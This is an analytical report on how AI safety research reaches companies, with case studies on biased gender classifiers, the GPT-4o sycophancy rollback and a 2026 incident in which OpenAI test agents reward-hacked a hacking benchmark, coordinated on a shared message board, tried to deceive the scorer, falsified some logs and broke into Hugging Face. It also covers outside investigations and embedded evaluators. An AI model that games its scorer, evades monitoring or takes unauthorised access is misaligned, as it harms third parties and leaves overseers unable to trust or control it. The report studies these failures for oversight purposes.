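Comparing companies with each other helps separate the influence of tradition from that of commercial interest. IBM and Anthropic both need to make money, but IBM has written much more about fairness and Anthropic much more about alignment. Their founders' and researchers' beliefs probably explain some of this difference. Their customers may explain the rest, since IBM sells to banks and governments that have to worry about discrimination law. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is clearer evidence of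 outside pressure, because the company restored persuasion to its published list of risks when the law changed, and there is no sign that its staff had adopted a different philosophy.

Commercial and legal pressure seems to best explain which subjects companies leave out, and tradition seems to best explain which of the remaining subjects they choose. For universities, the lack of data matters more, along with the habit of rewarding papers that researchers can finish quickly with the models at hand. A university researcher who wanted to study addiction to chatbots would need either the company's records or the money to follow several thousand users for a year.

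## Three known risks and who acted on them

Researchers who find a risk still need someone to fix it. Three cases are documented well enough to trace by date: gender-classification software that misclassified darker-skinned women, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers. In each case, someone noticed at least part of the problem before the company responsible dealt with it.

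### An audit that named companies

Several companies sell gender classifiers, software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Researchers knew well before 2018 that software for analysing faces worked better for some people than for others. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites a 2012 study which found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, reported that gender classifiers did worse on women's faces than on men's.

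As far as Buolamwini and Gebru knew, nobody had yet measured how well gender classifiers worked on darker-skinned women in particular. The standard test photographs made that difficult. In one collection the US government had released, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They wanted parliaments with many women, in some countries where most people have dark skin and others where most have light skin. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers compared the three darkest types with the three lightest. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives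 the share of each group that the software misclassified.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test, but they account for 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points in Microsoft's overall error rate (0.213 × 20.8), or about 70% of its mistakes. A customer who saw only the overall rates in the last column might have thought all three products worked fairly well. The companies' documentation didn't give even an overall figure on a standard test.

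Poor photographs could have caused some of this, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking at the South African results alone, because the photographs there were good and the members had a wide range of skin types. All three products again did worst on darker-skinned women, who accounted for every mistake Microsoft's product made. Microsoft's perfect score on lighter-skinned South Africans means less because they were only 91 of the 437 members.

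On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent the three companies a version of the paper that didn't name them. The *New York Times* covered the study on February 9, 2018, and linked to the published paper, which named the companies. The auditors presented it at a conference on February 24. Microsoft, one of the three companies, was Gebru's employer.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon, which had promoted its facial recognition to police, and Kairos, a smaller firm. The overall figures for the named companies are the 2017 results minus the improvements Raji and Buolamwini reported.

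| | Named in 2018 | Error on everyone, August 2018 | Error on darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Under 1% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | Under 2% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | About 4% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | 6.6% | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | 8.7% | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. If those counts start when the companies received the paper, IBM released its new version the day before the conference presentation. IBM was the fastest but improved the least. Its new version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women, while Microsoft cut its error rate for that group by more than 90%.

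Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors together pressured each to improve, because none wanted to be the one that hadn't. Their comparison fits this explanation but is too weak to prove it. They had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so those companies might have improved too, from an even worse start. They also didn't choose the two at random. Kairos had already discussed the study in public, so it was under some pressure even though the study hadn't named it, and its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. The named companies might also have already planned updates.

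The improvement looks real. The auditors hadn't given the test photographs to any company, so nobody could simply train a product on them. But the paper did list the six parliaments, and a determined company could have collected the same photographs from their websites. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of university research changing commercial products, even though one of the two authors worked in industry.

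Before the audit, the most important number wasn't public, so poor communication was not the main failure. The companies could have measured it themselves with a better set of photographs, and there is no public evidence of whether they never checked or checked and kept quiet. After the paper came out in February 2018, a lack of communication is a poor excuse for Amazon. It could have read the paper, but half a year later it was still selling a product that misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

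### A warning that didn't stop a release

In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic and their co-authors published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that AI assistants from several companies told users what they wanted to hear, and that people rating answers sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. Because companies use such ratings to train their models, the paper also explained why sycophancy happens.

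About 18 months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

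The likely cause was similar to the one in the 2023 paper. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on different qualities, such as correctness or safety. In this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

Rewarding a model for popular answers can make it sycophantic even if nobody intends that. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If popularity counts for 20% of the reward and quality for the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If popularity counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.74, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

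OpenAI put the update through most of its usual checks before release. Automated tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly looked for harm by malicious users, a different problem from being too agreeable with ordinary ones.

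OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in any of the tests it used to decide on releases. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's published rules for its models discouraged such behavior.

Some experts who tried the model by hand noticed that its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't specifically call it sycophantic, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's unease should outweigh good test scores and happy users. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

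OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal signals showed that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that chief executive Sam Altman had publicly admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". Experts told Goldman that the general problem had no easy fix.

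OpenAI knew about sycophancy, had written it into its rules and had staff who studied something similar, so the failure here wasn't in communication between researchers. The people deciding on the release had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against the metrics that favoured the update. The 2023 paper couldn't supply one, because it couldn't show whether the April 2025 update was worse than the previous version. OpenAI was aware of the risk and had some evidence of it, but didn't consider that sufficient reason to act.

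The paper may still have had some effect. OpenAI was already limiting sycophancy through its main reward signal, and the earlier research might have contributed to that, though OpenAI's account doesn't mention the paper.

Strauss and colleagues, whose counts of research topics appeared in the previous section, treat the episode as proof that companies neglect what happens after release. In the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), they criticise OpenAI for not thinking it necessary to monitor for such behaviour. They seem to have misread OpenAI. In the passage they quote, OpenAI says it had no "deployment evaluations" for sycophancy, meaning tests before a release. It did monitor the model after release, which was part of why it withdrew the model within days.

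They also quote Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks it was an honest technical mistake, because OpenAI's culture is more about giving users something valuable than about keeping them hooked. They reply that competition for market share makes companies rush. OpenAI says it went ahead with the launch because the tests looked good and doesn't mention a deadline, which supports Lambert's view slightly more. But a company is unlikely to volunteer that it was in a hurry. The explanations also overlap, because a company that takes users' approval as its main evidence of quality may release a flattering model without a cynical motive.

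Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems like this block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a score. This is a much bigger change than withdrawing one update. It seems to have resulted from four days of complaints and bad publicity, although the research had been publicly available for 18 months.

### An attack that OpenAI's own alarms had hinted at

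In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers with more safeguards than it had in the test.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Its developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for ways to cheat and began leaving each other notes on a shared internal software service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07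 ÷ 700)).

Earning a reward in an unintended way like this is called reward hacking. OpenAI had been publishing research about it for ten years, so the general risk was already known. The dates below, from OpenAI's August 26 technical report, show when people noticed this instance.

| 2026 | What people knew and did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
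| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5–6 | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the software service. They rebuild it and report the flaw to its developer |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who did it |
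| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | Another alarm goes off, this time about agents inside OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realises that its agents were probably the attackers |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

About six and a half weeks passed between the first observation and the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had taken and found that Hugging Face had already done so while investigating the break-in. Hugging Face's decision to go public on July 16 probably helped, because the alarm on July 19 did not point to another company.

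Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its importance, although colleagues had seen agents use it in May. That was a failure of communication within one company. On June 27, by contrast, the staff who responded knew about both the message board and the unusual network activity, but the test continued. Better communication wouldn't have helped in that case unless it had reached someone with a different idea of what was dangerous.

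OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Someone in security may see a strange but harmless test, while someone who studies alignment may see models coordinating against their instructions. This resembles the difference in epistemic cultures between universities and companies, except that here both groups worked for the same employer.

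OpenAI also had evidence that nobody had examined in time. When staff later reviewed records of the models' written reasoning, they found that cheating had become more common during training. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating, which taught the models to do it more. OpenAI had been monitoring the reasoning of agents that its own programmers used, but it monitored models in training and testing less closely.

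University researchers could have done almost nothing to prevent the attack, because they had no access to the main model or the test records and probably didn't know the model existed. Hugging Face had the strongest reason to want a warning, but OpenAI didn't know there was anything to warn Hugging Face about.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day as OpenAI's own account.

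METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online, but METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents had a general way of cheating on the test within four hours. But they assumed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, and they spent days working on ways around a check that OpenAI apparently hadn't built.

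If the agents were only looking for answers, hiding the answers better might be enough to prevent a repeat. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, developers also need to remove impossible tasks and make sure training doesn't reward deception.

OpenAI and METR also differ on whether agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI said none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders or monitors use. METR found small false entries in about 7% of the records it examined. Most of these entries were apparently experiments, but METR could not rule out that agents had deleted something. The two statements may refer to different records, and METR could not address the difference because it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

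METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to help analyze the records, which were far too long for three people to read. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR said that the model made mistakes, tended to accept the agents' own view of events, and could in principle have lied to the investigators.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could cover. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how well OpenAI responded, and its plans to prevent another incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI hadn't removed anything important. METR also admitted that it had thought about how its wording might discourage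 other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions.

A reader who commented on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted companies to give investigators the access and independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and thought the law should require this after serious incidents. METR has its own, longer list of what a full investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and could take weeks or months.

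The reader's criticism is fair, but the limited investigation was still much better than none. In a few weeks, METR established what hundreds of agents had done and corrected the account of the probable motive. It was not allowed to investigate the most important question, which is why people at OpenAI let the test continue in June. Unless courts or governments obtain more information, the public has only the company's word on that. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena.

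OpenAI has since changed the rule that mattered most in June. If its monitoring system now reports something severe and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company tested the claim on an attack it already understood, and METR didn't check it.

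### What made companies act

Published research by itself had little visible effect on the decisions in these cases. Companies still sold inaccurate gender classifiers in 2017 after the findings of 2012 and 2015, and the 2023 paper on sycophancy didn't prevent the GPT-4o update. No one stopped the hacking test in June 2026, despite a decade of research on reward hacking. In each case the research described a general tendency, while the company had to decide about a particular product or test on a particular day.

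Public pressure worked faster. Three companies improved their gender classifiers within about six months of receiving the audit, and OpenAI reversed its update four days after the release began. In both cases, critics could point to a specific product and a failure that anybody could understand. The problems were also fairly easy to fix, since OpenAI still had the old version of GPT-4o and IBM had a new classifier ready in just over two months. Public pressure would probably work less well against a fault that nobody knows how to fix, or one that users enjoy and don't complain about.

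Outside investigators with access to a company can discover things that neither a published paper nor a public campaign could. METR did this at OpenAI, but only after the harm, and it had no power to make OpenAI change anything. OpenAI was already making changes before METR published. An outsider working inside the company in May might have recognised the importance of the message board earlier, which is part of the case for embedded evaluators. But OpenAI's own staff saw the same activity and didn't stop it, so another observer would have helped only if someone had been required to listen to them.

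The distance between universities and companies was the main obstacle only for gender classification. With sycophancy, the knowledge came from one company and the failure happened at another, between the people who studied the problem and the people who approved releases. With Hugging Face, OpenAI had the crucial information all along. More contact with academics would have helped little in the last two cases.

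Three cases can't show how often any of this happens. Each became public because something went badly wrong or because researchers returned to check. A company that reads a paper and quietly fixes its product causes no scandal and often leaves no record, so these cases probably make published research look less effective than it is. They also leave out risks that nobody discovered. And since the public pressure always came with a specific finding about a named product, readers can't tell from these cases how much of the effect came from the pressure and how much from better information.

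A better test would be to take a random sample of published findings about commercial AI products and recheck each product a year later. Auditors could also name a random half of the companies they test and inform the others privately, to measure how much difference publicity makes. Customers of the unnamed companies would get no warning until the experiment ended.

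## Ways of connecting the two communities, and how well they work

The doctoral student who finds the chatbot's problem with spelling doesn't know how many patients it affects, but she could find out if she had access to the company's records. Universities, companies and governments have tried many ways of moving people, money, models and information between academia and companies, but in most of them the company still decides what to let through.

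### Professors on leave

Joint appointments let professors see inside a company, though the dispute over Facebook's version, described earlier, was partly about whether such people can speak freely. Leave has the advantage of being temporary. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. He designed a watermark for ChatGPT's text, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers wouldn't notice but a detector could pick up, and described it publicly within months.

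OpenAI built a working version of the watermark but did not release it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that staff had argued about the tool for roughly two years, and that nearly a third of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. This is only one case, but it shows the usual limit of such visits, since Aaronson had much less influence over what OpenAI did than over what it was able to do.

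### Company grants and the tobacco comparison

Companies also pay academics to do safety research at their own universities. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Five months later it dissolved the team behind the programme, which left a second round uncertain. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) cite this programme and one run by the UK's AI Security Institute as examples of funding aimed mainly at technical work. They think such funding discourages researchers from proposing work on AI's effects on people.

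*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, makes a broader case against company money by comparing large technology companies with the tobacco industry. In the 1950s, as evidence linking smoking to cancer grew, American tobacco companies set up a research body that paid respected scientists. The companies could then say they took the question seriously, while much of the money went to research on other causes of disease.

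The Abdallas argue that technology companies get the same four benefits from funding academics: they look socially responsible, gain influence over universities' decisions and events, affect what individual scientists choose to study, and find out which academics already hold convenient views. At MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, more than half of the AI professors whose funding the Abdallas could trace had received money from large technology companies.

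Their argument doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. Suppose a field has 100 equally productive research groups, 50 studying alignment and 50 studying discrimination, and companies pay for enough staff and computing power to double the alignment groups' output. Alignment's share of the papers rises from half to two-thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. A student choosing a topic would then see more papers, jobs and supervisors in alignment.

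There are good replies to the concern that company funding biases academics. The Abdallas counted who had received money, which doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and companies probably prefer to fund people who were already successful. The MIT group behind the Brookings essay takes company money, for example, but its essay called for outside audits of industry's most consequential systems. The tobacco industry also paid to create doubt about whether its product was dangerous, whereas much of the safety research that AI companies fund assumes their products could be. The objection that talk of future dangers distracts from present ones is about which topics researchers choose, not what they conclude.

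The comparison therefore seems persuasive about which questions get asked but rather weak about the answers. A funder could test it by tracking applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant, and checking whether their topics and conclusions diverge. Bo and colleagues suggest that conferences and journals require authors to disclose conflicts of interest, which would help readers but not change the supply of money.

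### Access on the company's terms

Most academics access the leading models the same way customers do, sometimes with free credits. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which is plenty for testing how a model handles misspelt questions. But researchers don't get records of real use, such as the questions patients ask, and they can use a model only as long as the company keeps it running.

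In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for programming. About a hundred academic papers had used it, and nobody could have repeated those experiments without it. After researchers complained, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to them. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that scientists who build their work around a current model still run this risk. Nobody can withdraw a model that a researcher has already downloaded, so important experiments are worth repeating on a downloaded model, even if it is weaker.

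Academics have more experience requesting usage data from social media companies than from AI developers, and that experience isn't encouraging. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had supplied to researchers left out about half of its American users, after an Italian academic noticed that the numbers didn't match another Facebook report. Facebook, now Meta, also worked with outside academics on large experiments around the 2020 US election, and appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as an observer. He judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics had to rely on Meta's staff to learn what data existed.

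### Permission to look for faults

Testing a chatbot for dangerous behaviour can break its terms of use. A company may close the account of someone who asks for weapon instructions, even if that person is a researcher who wants to report the answer. The film artist Reid Southen said Midjourney banned him in the winter of 2023–24 after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

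In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support. The promise not to ban people is harder to put into practice than the promise not to sue, because criminals can also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for people. In 2025 many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer affected. These would suit the student, whose discovery may apply to several chatbots and isn't the kind of security bug that companies usually pay people to report.

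Software companies have used similar safe harbour rules for decades, and outsiders report many security holes to them, which is some reason for optimism. But a safe harbour only protects people who test systems they can already access. It would not have helped before the Hugging Face attack, because no outsider could have tested the model that did most of the damage.

### Public computers and government testers

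Publicly funded computers would let academics train larger models without asking a company. The planned budget of the National AI Research Resource in the United States is $2.6 billion over six years, according to Brookings. Spread evenly, that is about $433 million a year, less than a third of what Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. The pilot, which began in 2024, also relied partly on computing power and credits donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so academics who used it still depended partly on industry.

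One Brookings argument for such spending is that basic research and product development overlap in AI, whereas in many other fields universities do the research and companies turn it into products. The transformer, for example, came out of basic research at Google and soon went into industry's models. Universities therefore can't do only basic research and leave the expensive systems to industry. Brookings also recommends paying top academics more, as Canada does through its research chairs, and admitting more skilled immigrants, so that universities can hire people the companies haven't already taken.

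Government institutes can get a closer look at what is happening inside a company, which access to public computers doesn't provide. In late 2024 the UK's institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The companies had agreed to this voluntarily. Ministers also influence what such institutes look for. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one dropped "Safety" from its name. That is a discouraging sign for academics worried about discrimination, although it may matter little for research on weapons or hacking.

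### Studies that need human participants

Some questions need the strengths of both companies and universities. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, researchers need many users, which companies have, and independent ethical oversight, which universities have. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, about 71% of them academics, and interviewed 17 about this kind of research. In every field compared, participants valued such research more than they practised it.

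Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, with an average rating of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. One interviewee gave up a study that would have cost $300,000 after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some students said their supervisors discouraged such work, and one planned to include it in a doctorate that would still look like ordinary AI research.

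In Bo and colleagues' survey, both social and technical researchers preferred studies of people to other methods when a risk was serious and immediate. Social researchers rated these studies 0.74 points higher than other methods, and technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher (0.74 − 0.32). Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue studies of people, but the figures show only that their preference was weaker, not which group judged the studies' value correctly.

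Three interviewees said that the lack of formal ethics review outside universities hinders research with people. Two of them worked for non-profits, so the evidence about companies comes from one person. Two other interviewees mentioned a well-known example of what can go wrong. In 2012 Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to test whether moods spread from person to person. A Cornell University researcher co-wrote the resulting paper, but the university decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it. The collaboration therefore produced an academic paper without the university oversight it should have brought to Facebook's data.

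The interviews show some mutual distrust but give little evidence of how common it is. A manager at a non-profit objected to the assumption that AI companies' research must be right because they employ the best scientists. A student guessed that there was "probably some prejudice" among safety researchers, and that they feel little good work has come from traditional academia. Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits act as go-betweens, arranging for academics to study company data under independent ethical oversight. This seems sensible, though the non-profit would still need a company willing to share its data.

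### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it wasn't neutral, but the Hugging Face attack supports the first reason.

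On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported a month later that nobody had settled who should pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

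Anthropic's first choice of assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, was odd. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a business partner.

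The next appointment was much more convincing. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had admitted a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

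UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the top tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for the state, so a bank can't choose or remove them.

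### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's earlier work suggests what this kind of access can achieve. METR reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. After reviewing a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

In August 2026, a month before the two chief executives made their promises, METR began a larger project to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic describes the project as separate from those promises. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, whereas the Hugging Face investigators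 had six days on site.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gave 1.9 times, but including other developers' models reduced this to 1.4. METR said the figures might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

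Outsiders would have struggled to discover this. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace, and the unreleased models also make that statement less reassuring than it was at the time.

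METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the company's overall speedup had passed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. An academic who read only the public version wouldn't have known how close the estimated speedup was to a factor of two.

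Readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster too. This is probably true, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing, and nobody outside can tell how many of the redactions were necessary.

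### OpenAI's narrower version

On November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms. The table compares these with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
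|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can examine | About as much as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | Mainly people OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
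| Main limits on publishing | Narrow categories of redaction | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased OpenAI model and can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results about that model. This restriction is troubling because outsiders know least about unreleased models.

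Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' terms are public and readers can check them.

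OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It has also promised them things that outsiders rarely see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to a list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners and its decision to do this voluntarily, but thinks it clearly falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right, since Transluce, which has no reason to belittle its own project, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

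Goodfire is closer to a supplier than an inspector. It studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't determine who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less, regardless of the terms of the contract.

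Even a well-informed evaluator has no power to stop a company's work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. This worry is realistic, because OpenAI's own staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack and the test continued.

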